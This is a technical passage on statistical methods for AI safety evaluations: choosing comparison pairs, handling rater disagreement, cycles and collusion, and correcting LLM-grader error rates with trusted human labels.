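An evaluator who controls the pairing can choose pairs that raise $\lambda_2$. *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (Osting, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways to do this for least-squares ranking, where noise in the margins can change the scores by an amount proportional to $1/\lambda_2$.

The simplest way to choose pairs is to draw each one at random, whether or not raters have already compared it. Another is to draw at random but not repeat a pair until raters have compared every pair. A third, the greedy method, calculates the pattern $v$ that gives the minimum in the formula for $\lambda_2$, then adds the pair with the largest $(v_i - v_j)^2$. The two items in this pair are the ones that the current graph connects most weakly.

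In the six-response example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.44 when C–D is the only comparison between the groups. The greedy method could add A–F next, which raises $\lambda_2$ to 1, and would then add B–E, which raises it to 2. These are the same two comparisons that made the corrupted one visible. The method chooses pairs based on which pairs raters have already compared, not on which responses won, so it avoids the problem with pairing by current scores.

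Greedy choice helps most when comparisons are scarce. As their number grows, random sampling without repeats becomes as effective, and with very many items all three methods perform similarly. Osting and colleagues give approximate formulas that show how much repeats lower $\lambda_2$ in a small study. With 16 items and about 62 comparisons, $\lambda_2$ is about 43% of the average number of comparisons per item if no pair repeats, and about 24% if pairs can repeat. In simulations where 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped at random, greedy choice still performed best, but its advantage was smaller when more labels were flipped.

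For small studies, they recommend choosing pairs greedily until raters have compared about half of all pairs, then sampling randomly without repeats. For very large studies, they recommend plain random sampling, because the greedy method requires too much computation and separate workers can draw random pairs without coordinating.

### Rules for collecting comparisons

The least-compared item limits detection across the whole design. On a random graph, $\lambda_2$ stays close to that item's number of comparisons, and on any graph it can't be much higher. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of comparisons for every item instead of aiming for an average. An item needs at least $2k+1$ comparisons, each with a different opponent, to tolerate $k$ corrupted ones, so tolerating two takes five. The same minimum applies to the comparisons between any two groups, such as responses to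 two kinds of prompt. This prevents the failure in the six-response example, where one false margin reversed the order of the groups without being detected.

Having different raters judge some of the same pairs shows how noisy the labels are. If each rater independently makes a mistake on 10% of pairs with a clear answer, two raters will disagree on 18% of them. An evaluator who sees 36 disagreements in 200 repeated pairs can therefore estimate a 10% error rate, which helps decide how many comparisons a method such as trimming should drop. Without repeats, an evaluator may mistake ordinary errors for corruption, or the reverse. But repeats use up comparisons that could strengthen the graph, and they don't reveal mistakes that all the raters share. It makes sense to reach the minimum number of links first, then repeat a random sample of pairs.

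Raters' workloads should also overlap. If one person judges every comparison between the weapons responses and the self-harm responses, and thinks the weapons responses are worse, that opinion is indistinguishable from a real difference in harmfulness. Methods that estimate raters' reliability can't help, because nobody else's judgements bear on that difference. At least three people should judge the comparisons between any two groups of responses, so that two can outvote one unusual rater.

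Finally, the evaluator should assign raters to pairs at random so that dishonest raters can't concentrate on one item. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 comparisons among 100 models, and a colluding group casts 200 of the votes. With random assignment, each model appears in about 200 comparisons, and the group judges its target in about four of them. If the group's members can choose their pairs, they can cast all 200 votes on the target, slightly more than the 196 or so from honest raters. A public leaderboard loses much of this protection if visitors can skip pairs until their target appears.

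## Disagreement and cycles that are not errors

Good links between items expose contradictions, but some contradictions aren't mistakes. The outlier methods assume that the items have one true order. If raters disagree about what counts as harm, there may be no such order, and the methods can discard honest labels to produce one.

### Three consistent groups and a cyclic majority

Suppose 300 raters compare three models for safety, and each rater judges all three pairs. The models have different weaknesses, and the raters belong to three groups of 100 that worry about different harms.

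| What the group worries about most | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | A | B | C |
| Slurs | B | C | A |
| Instructions for violence | C | A | B |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but 200 of the 300 raters say that A is safer than B, 200 say that B is safer than C, and 200 say that C is safer than A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

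A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one. Cycle-based detection does more damage. The order A, B, C agrees with 500 of the 900 labels, the most any order can. A method that picks this order and deletes every label that contradicts it would remove 400 honest labels, 200 each from the second and third groups. The remaining 500 labels would all match the first group's opinion. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B fit equally well, so one extra rater in any group would decide which group's opinion is kept.

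The vote totals can't show whether a cycle comes from disagreement or from error, but the individual records can help. Suppose the same totals came from error-prone raters whose votes were independent, each with a two-thirds chance of following the cycle. About a third of the raters would then contradict themselves, because

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

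In the example, nobody does. An evaluator should therefore look for cycles within each rater's own comparisons before deleting any pooled comparisons. This check requires some raters to judge all three pairs of a triangle.

A single rater can also produce a cycle without making an error. Someone who scores the models on medical advice, slurs and violence, and picks the model from each pair that is safer on two of the three, would produce this same cycle.

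### How much safety judgements differ

How much the example matters depends on how often people disagree about harm. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this in *DICES Dataset*. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For each conversation, they answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe.

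The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the other 104, about 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Any raters who shared the expert's concern were therefore outvoted on roughly 105 conversations, and a method that weights raters by their agreement with the majority would have penalised them for those labels. The experts define the rating guidelines, so their labels are good evidence of what the policy means but weaker evidence that the policy is right.

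Some of the disagreement is related to raters' backgrounds. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. Raters from 20 to 30 of these combinations rated each image. The probability that a woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups.

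These differences are real but small, so knowing someone's background does little to predict how they will label a particular image. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about, which lowers agreement.

Demographic background seems to explain even less of the disagreement in DICES, where *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which moral values or a rater's individual habits predicted safety labels better than broad demographic categories. The experts who judged mental-health responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed in ways that reflected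 different clinical philosophies. An evaluator who checks only for demographic patterns could therefore mistake a lot of principled disagreement for noise.

### Raters who reject the categories

In *Just a Strange Pic* (AIES 2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed all 5,372 optional comments left by Rastogi and colleagues' raters. The form offered bias, sexually explicit content and violence as kinds of harm, but many comments didn't fit any of these. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images the rater had not marked as harmful. Some raters treated a distorted face as a technical flaw, while one took such a face as a sign of pain.

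The scores also depended on whether raters were judging harm to themselves or to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women's two scores were closer together than men's, and the difference between men and women stayed almost the same when the researchers left out the 350 sexual or gender-related images. A label of "harmful" that doesn't specify to whom therefore mixes two questions that different groups answer differently.

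Raters left comments on only 16.8% of their ratings, and a third of raters left none, so the comments show what kinds of reasoning occur but not how common each kind is.

Many raters judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions told them to prioritise the image. Wang and colleagues consider this useful reasoning that the task failed to capture. Oesterling and colleagues, who found some DICES raters judging the user's messages too, call it a misunderstanding of the task. Their view is more convincing for an evaluation of responses, because raters were not asked to judge the user's messages. But if many raters do this, the evaluator should consider adding a separate question about the prompt.

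Other disagreements in DICES are harder to resolve because the policy didn't clearly cover the chatbot's replies. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a false claim, or because it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled these replies safe.

### When preference and safety diverge

Disagreement can depend as much on the criterion as on the rater. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* also scored the answers they compared, so Elhassan and colleagues could check preferences directly against safety scores in about 5,160 comparisons with complete data. The preferred answer had a lower harmlessness score than the rejected one in 4.0% of these comparisons, and a lower accuracy score in 2.1%.

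Outright contradictions are therefore uncommon. The preferred answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, but most of these were ties, which made up about 42% of all comparisons. Something other than harmlessness must have decided the preference in those ties. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The two sets of features scored 0.59 and 0.55 on a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and all the features together scored 0.73.

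Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features. Completeness seems to matter more than that label suggests, because a medical answer that omits a warning can hurt someone. Still, a clinician who prefers the clearer of two equally harmless answers has made no error and has provided no information about which is safer.

Flipping contradictory preferences, as they propose, would change at most about 6% of these labels, and each flip would record a preference that the clinician didn't express. They also recommend publishing the harmlessness failure rate alongside the preference ranking, which would keep both judgements intact.

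### Filtering out inconsistent questions

One reply to the objection is that many cycles, especially those from model graders, come from unstable judgements rather than competing values. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes a method for removing such cycles before ranking.

1. Reword each question several times without changing its meaning.
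2. Have a grader compare every pair of models on each version, which gives one comparison graph per version.
3. Count the cycles of three or four models in each graph, ignoring those made only of ties.
4. Keep the graphs with the fewest cycles and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them.

They tested 20 models on the 80 questions in MT-Bench, each in five versions, and kept the best half of the graphs in each of eight categories. The table shows the average distance between the resulting rankings and Arena's across the categories, from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Prometheus is a smaller open model built for grading.

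| Comparisons used | GPT-5 as grader | Prometheus as grader |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each question | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All versions, no filter | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| At most two low-cycle versions of each question | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Lowest-cycle graphs from any question | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The filter helped on average, including when the filtered and unfiltered rankings used the same number of grader calls. With each grader, the filtered ranking beat the unfiltered one in five of the eight categories but did worse on humanities questions.

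With GPT-5, choosing the most consistent wordings of every question was no better than using everything (third row), so most of the improvement seems to come from dropping whole questions on which the grader's comparisons were cyclic. Dropping them may be acceptable for a general leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation those questions could be the ones where models fail in different ways or where the definition of harm is contested.

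In the three-group example, the filter would keep every comparison if it were applied to each rater separately, and the cycle would return when the evaluator pooled the labels. If the filter were applied to the majority's comparisons, it would detect a cycle and could drop the whole question.

The supporting theory shows that majority voting needs about half as many graphs if none of them contains a cycle. This result assumes one true order and independent errors, and the count includes only graphs that pass the filter. With 20 models and a grader that is right 75% of the time, fewer than one graph in $10^{20}$ would be free of cycles, so any practical filter has to accept some graphs with cycles. Huang, Sun and Yang acknowledge that the ranking is only an approximation if preferences are truly cyclic, and that a consistently biased grader can pass the filter.

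Another drawback is the number of comparisons. Five versions of 80 questions require 76,000 per grader instead of 15,200, and the filter then discards half of them.

### Giving up the single ranking

Another reply accepts that there may be no single order. A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory, gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues explain it in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of votes for model $i$ over model $j$ minus the share for $j$ over $i$. The lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that

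$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j.$$

A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any fixed opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets probability 1. In the three-group example, each model gets probability one third, which represents the cycle without deleting any labels. Adding identical copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities.

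The weakness is that a small change in who votes can change the result sharply. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Within each group, every preference is 80% to 20%. If English speakers get 51% of the weight, model 1 beats both others and gets probability 1. If they get 49%, the majority preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each.

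The robust version protects against this by maximising the worst result over a range of possible mixtures of groups. In its most cautious form, it considers every group $k$ separately and solves

$$\max_p\ \min_{k,\,j}\ \sum_i p_i M^{(k)}_{ij},$$

where $M^{(k)}$ contains that group's margins. For the two language groups, the answer is two-thirds on model 1 and one-third on model 2, whatever the groups' sizes. This lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any opponent. Choosing model 1 alone guarantees only 20%, because Spanish speakers strongly prefer model 3 to it. A setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 limits how much of the weight can move between groups, and at 0 the method is an ordinary maximal lottery.

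Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena users by the language of their prompts. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery gave it about 36%, DeepSeek R1 30%, a version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 7%. On held-out votes, making the robust lottery more cautious raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones.

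The lottery doesn't produce a leaderboard, and a regulator who needs to know whether one model is safer than another may find a set of probabilities hard to use. The evaluator also has to decide which groups to protect. A group that matters but isn't in the data, such as people with a particular illness, gets no protection.

Attackers can also exploit robust lotteries. In the most cautious form, a group's influence doesn't depend on its size, so 50 colluding accounts that pass as a separate group can constrain the result as much as 50,000 honest users. A smaller $\rho$ reduces this risk but also weakens the protection for real minorities.

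### Telling an error from a disagreement

An evaluator can avoid some of these trade-offs by investigating unusual labels before choosing how to combine them. The table gives the expected results of four useful follow-up checks.

| Cause of the unusual label | Does the rater repeat it later? | Do others in the same group agree? | Does it survive a restated rule? | Does the rater's reason fit the guideline? |
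|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually not | No | Usually not | No |
| A misread rule | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Sincere disagreement | Yes | Often | Yes | Often |
| Sabotage | Yes | If coordinated | Yes | If prepared |

The cheapest check is to have raters label the same items twice. Someone who clicks "safe" or "unsafe" at random has only about a 1% chance of repeating at least nine of ten labels. However, a rater who clicks "safe" every time will repeat all ten, so the test items should include some obviously unsafe responses. An honest rater may change their mind about a borderline response.

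Rastogi and colleagues divide agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The highest ratio was 1.39, for the youngest Black raters. Testing many groups will produce some high ratios by chance. Of 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, four had ratios significantly above 1, but only two remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A low ratio doesn't prove a label is wrong, because people can share a moral view without sharing an age or ethnicity.

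Restating the rule separates misreading from disagreement. The evaluator might say "judge only the reply, even if the request is vile" and ask for the label again. Raters in the majority should get the same reminder, since they may be the ones who misread the rule. The wording shouldn't hint at the expected answer, or sincere dissenters may give in.

Raters' stated reasons are the most informative check, but also the easiest to fake. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision, and may invent a justification afterwards. Their method instead infers each rater's rules from the rater's labels. It lists the concepts in each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a model changing the subject, and finds a short set of rules that predicts which texts the rater marks unsafe. The rules predicted 71% to 91% of the labels from five model graders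 and two sets of human reference labels.

An evaluator can then test a rule by editing the text to remove the concept and asking for a new label. In tests with model graders, the rules correctly predicted the new label for most edited texts. Raters don't have to explain their labels, but the method needs many labels from each rater, and a saboteur's labels can also follow a clear rule.

None of the four checks reliably separates sincere disagreement from well-prepared sabotage. The evaluator needs evidence about the raters to do that, such as who pays them, whether their accounts are independent and whether they chose which items to judge.

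### What to do with dissent

Keeping every dissenting label is risky even when all the raters are honest. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that the combined model flags anything any of these groups considers harmful. Most groups in DICES had rules that flagged conversations the majority had called safe. But the combined model also inherits each group's false alarms. If 12 groups each wrongly flag 2% of harmless responses, and their mistakes are independent, the combined model flags about 22% of harmless responses. One careless or dishonest group could raise that rate much further.

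A less obvious problem with discounting dissent is that raters who notice a harm others miss will look like outliers. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters tended to label this unsafe, apparently because they read it as medical advice, while less educated raters tended to label it safe. Either view could be the more sensible one, but an outlier method would discount the labels of whichever group was smaller.

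The evidence an evaluator needs should depend on what they plan to do with a label. Deleting it requires evidence of an error, such as the rater labeling the same item differently a second time or changing the label after a neutral reminder of the rule. A label that merely contradicts the majority should stay in the dataset, marked as disputed.

The evaluator can then calculate the results with and without the disputed labels. Suppose the majority marks 80 of model A's 1,000 responses unsafe and 100 of model B's 1,000. A minority gives repeatable, well-reasoned "unsafe" labels to another 40 of A's responses and 5 of B's. A is safer by the majority's standard, with 8% of its responses unsafe compared with 10% of B's. Including the minority's labels raises the rates to 12% for A and 10.5% for B, which reverses the order. The evaluator should publish both pairs of figures, because which model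 is safer depends on whose definition of harm the reader accepts.

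## Using a small trusted sample to correct the results

Once an evaluator has defined harm, careful readers can apply the definition to a few hundred responses. Their labels serve as the truth, so any difference between them and the ordinary labels for the same responses is error. Comparing the two sets therefore measures the bias that raters or graders share, which consistency checks can't do.

Suppose graders choose between two equally safe responses and pick the one that opens with an apology 65% of the time. If careful readers pick it 50% of the time, the graders' bias is 15 percentage points. About 85 pairs labeled by careful readers would give an 80% chance of detecting this bias. A million more grader votes would only make the 65% estimate more precise.

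The trusted labels, like CARE's human-rated anchors, must be free of the bias they are meant to measure, and careful reading alone doesn't guarantee this. When Gao had two people check 80 responses, one of them twice misjudged harmful text because the response opened with a refusal. At least two people should therefore read each response in the trusted sample without seeing the graders' verdicts.

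### Drawing the sample

The evaluator should draw the trusted sample at random when estimating a rate, but reading the most suspicious items is a better way to find errors worth fixing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic graders with human labels on 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. The graders disagreed with one another on only 112 responses, and reading those, about a tenth of the data, would have found 39 of the 48 responses that people judged harmful.

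The same 112 responses would give a terrible estimate of the harm rate, because 35% of them were harmful compared with 4.6% overall. An evaluator who combines suspicious items with random ones has to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In Zhu and colleagues' check of toxicity labels, reviewers disputed 41.5% of 1,000 flagged labels and 18.9% of 1,000 unflagged ones. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 30%. But flagged comments made up only 4.82% of the data, so the weighted rate is

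$$0.0482 \times 41.5\% + 0.9518 \times 18.9\% \approx 20\%.$$

The sample has to include unflagged items, because any harm the grader missed is among them. People labelled only flagged responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so it could correct attack success rates for precision but not for recall. A few unflagged items are not enough. For example, a grader might flag 1,000 of 10,000 responses, of which 220 are harmful. If people read 300 of the other 9,000 and find no harm, the upper 95% limit on the rate of missed harm is still roughly 3/300, or 1%, so there could be about 90 missed cases.

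### Correcting a rate with precision and recall

The correction comes from counting the correctly flagged responses in two ways. Out of $N$ responses, the grader flags $N \times \text{reported rate}$, and a share of these equal to its precision is truly harmful. Equally, $N \times \text{true rate}$ responses are harmful, and the grader catches a share equal to its recall. Setting the two counts equal gives

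$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

For the HarmBench classifier, with precision 0.835 and recall 0.974 in Gao's test, a reported 40% becomes

$$40\% \times \frac{0.835}{0.974} = 34.3\%.$$

Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiply the measured rate by precision alone. That gives 33.4% here, which is close because the classifier misses so few cases. The same correction fails badly for a grader with low recall. Qwen2.5-7B, with precision 0.940 and recall 0.174, would give a rate of about 8.4% on Gao's data when the true rate is 45%. Multiplying by precision lowers the estimate to 7.9%, and also dividing by recall raises it to 45%. Gao acknowledges that the precision correction doesn't account for low recall.

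Precision also changes with how common harm is, even if the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless responses stay the same. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless responses. If only 5% of responses were harmful, it would flag about 20% of all responses, and only 24% of those flags would be right. An evaluator who multiplied that 20% by the old precision of 0.835 would estimate that 17% of responses were harmful, more than three times the true rate.

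The 34.3% is therefore right only if precision and recall were measured on a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Gao's responses are not such a sample. The classifier flagged 53% of them, so if it flagged only 40% of another set, that suggests harm is rarer in that set and the classifier's precision is lower there.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The alternative uses the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless responses separately. Solving the opening formula for reported success rates gives

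$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where TPR is called sensitivity and $1-\text{FPR}$ is called specificity. With a TPR of 0.974 and an FPR of 0.16, a reported rate of 40% becomes 29.5%, almost five percentage points below the previous answer.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this version because it stays valid when the proportion of harmful responses differs between the trusted sample and the evaluation. It assumes that the classifier's two error rates are the same in both, which may not be true. On the 1,040 GCG responses, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 992. Its TPR was 56%, compared with 97.4% in Gao's data, and its FPR was 0.6%,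 compared with 16%. It reported a success rate of 3.2% when the true rate was 4.6%. Correcting the reported rate with the error rates from Gao's data gives −16%, which is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch can give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

A comparison also needs separate error rates for each model. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two equally vulnerable systems have reported rates of 0.60 and 0.46. Correcting each with its own TPR and FPR gives 0.50 for both. Using the average error rates for both gives 0.62 and 0.38, which widens the false gap from 14 points to about 23. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that allows different error rates in different parts of the data.

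The corrected figure also needs a wider margin of error. With $n$ graded responses, and $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses in the trusted sample, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2},$$

where $r$ is the reported rate and $\alpha$ the corrected one. Grading more responses shrinks only the first term. The denominator causes trouble when the grader is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also stresses. A grader that is right on 55% of each kind of response has a TPR − FPR of 0.1, so dividing by its square multiplies the variance by 100. With 100 trusted responses of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 35 points. Ignoring the grader and counting the harmful responses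 in a random trusted sample of 200 would give 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader equally accurate on both kinds of response must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to improve on using the trusted labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

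### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating error rates. Let $g$ be the grader's label and $t$ the trusted label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With $N$ responses that only the grader has labelled and $n$ trusted ones, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(t_j - g_j).$$

Suppose the grader flags 40% of 10,000 responses. On a trusted sample of 200 of them, it flags 42% and careful readers flag 31%, so the corrected estimate is 40 + 31 − 42 = 29%. The same formula works for scores on a scale.

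A tuned version multiplies the grader's labels by a number $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero, which leaves only the average of the trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the untuned version has a lower variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction, and that for yes/no labels the best $\lambda$ gives the lowest variance possible.

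The table applies their formulas to 10,000 graded responses and 200 trusted ones, with a true rate of 29.5% and a grader that has the HarmBench classifier's error rates in Gao's data.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 3.2 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.1 |

Prediction-powered inference has lower variance, but its trusted sample must represent the responses under evaluation. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the true rate is 50%. If the rate in the trusted sample is 25%, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate 10 points too low, while the sensitivity-specificity correction stays unbiased. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the better choice when an evaluator can draw a fresh random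 sample. The sensitivity-specificity correction is useful mainly for reusing a trusted sample from a similar set with a different share of harmful responses.

### Ranking models with a few human comparisons

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, apply the method to pairwise comparisons. For each model $m$, they estimate the chance that people prefer its answer to that of a randomly chosen rival:

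$$\hat\theta_m = \lambda\,G_m^{\text{large}} + \bigl(H_m^{\text{small}} - \lambda\,G_m^{\text{small}}\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the model's win rate according to the grader and $H$ its win rate according to people. "Large" is the set that only the grader has judged, and "small" is the set that people have judged as well.

The method gives each model a range of possible ranks. It calculates the joint uncertainty in all the win rates and checks whether one model in each pair is clearly ahead of the other. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly below it.

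The test used 12 models and Chatbot Arena comparisons that both people and model graders had judged. Each of 1,000 runs drew 6,336 comparisons and used the human verdict on 990 of them. The reference was the ranking from all 6,336 human verdicts. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After the correction, it differed for 3. GPT-4's verdicts alone also gave narrower ranges of possible ranks, which made the less accurate results look more certain.

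The correction helped only when the grader was good. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance of narrow ranges and agreement with the reference than using the 990 human verdicts alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not. Chatzi and colleagues also assume that the human verdicts are truthful, and note that someone with money at stake might vote strategically. Corrupting the small human set would corrupt the correction, so the evaluator should choose the raters for that set instead of relying on volunteers.

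### How many trusted labels a grader can save

How much human work can a grader replace? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, prove a limit for yes/no scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones, no unbiased method can make a random trusted sample worth more than

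$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size, however many responses the grader labels. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it grades. In that case the grader can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues consider a new model that is better than its grader at answering questions. In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe, so the condition depends less on capability. It holds whenever the grader's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of harmful responses. For a model that is safe 95% of the time, even a grader with 95% accuracy can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

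The actual saving can be much smaller. If the HarmBench classifier had the error rates from Gao's data and 5% of responses were harmful, it would be right 85% of the time, and 200 trusted labels combined with its grades would be worth about 250 trusted labels alone. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee any saving, because a grader that calls every response safe would be right 95% of the time but provide no information about which responses are harmful.

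Experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench gave similar results. With GPT-4 as the grader on MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two for all six models. With yes/no scores on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A sufficiently accurate grader can exceed this limit. If it makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to $2/\varepsilon$. For example, if 5% of the model's responses are harmful and the grader mislabels 0.5% of all responses, the grader could in principle reduce the number of trusted labels needed by up to a factor of 20. Judging whether a response is harmful may well be easier than some of the tasks in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, but an evaluator needs trusted labels to find out whether a grader is that accurate.

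### Keeping weak graders after calibration

With several graders, trusted labels can also show how much weight each verdict deserves. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* against keeping only the most accurate graders when the goal is a reliable probability for each verdict.

If the evaluator knows how each grader behaves, adding another grader can't make the best possible prediction worse. The new grader is useless only if its votes add no information to the others'. Even a grader that is usually wrong can help, because the evaluator can reverse its votes.

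Li tested this on four benchmarks with known answers. In each of 100 random splits, Li used half the labels to weight the graders and to fit a curve that converts the panel's combined score into a probability. Li used the other half to measure the loss, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Graders | Loss with the best five | Loss with all |
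|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel also needed fewer trusted labels, reaching a loss of 0.01 on RewardBench with 75, while the five best graders needed more than 300. On LLMBar, however, the ten best graders did about as well as all 53. Li recommends removing graders that are reliably below chance or that often fail to give a readable verdict.

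These losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the same panels before calibration. A wrong verdict adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. Yet the full JudgeBench panel was right only 73.9% of the time before calibration, and a curve that mostly rescales one score shouldn't remove nearly all of its errors. It could if the correct answer had the same code in almost every pair, because the curve could then predict that code regardless of the graders' scores. Until someone explains the gap, the theory is a better reason than these numbers to keep weak graders.

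For a single yes/no verdict, removing weak graders can still help. Before calibration, the three best graders on JudgeBench were right 80.3% of the time, more than six percentage points above the full panel.

### Choosing which verdicts to reread

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how risky each panel verdict is without using any trusted labels. Their score, SCUR, combines three warning signs:

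- the panel as a whole has no clear preference;
- individual graders are unsure, or their stated confidence doesn't match what the other graders' answers predict;
- the verdict changes when the answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

Each sign becomes a percentile $z$ between 0 and 1, relative to a set of unlabelled reference items, and

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \bigl[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\bigr]^{1/3}.$$

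One very high percentile is enough to raise SCUR sharply. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the graders agreed on an answer that contradicted the human label. The first two percentiles were ordinary (0.65 and 0.48), but the verdict was extremely sensitive to changes in the grading conditions, so the score was 0.97.

The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong overall and in the lowest-risk half of the test items. The last column gives the lowest error rate among four simpler uncertainty measures, each evaluated on its own lowest-risk half.

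| Benchmark | Test items | Error, all items | Error, lowest-risk half | Best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
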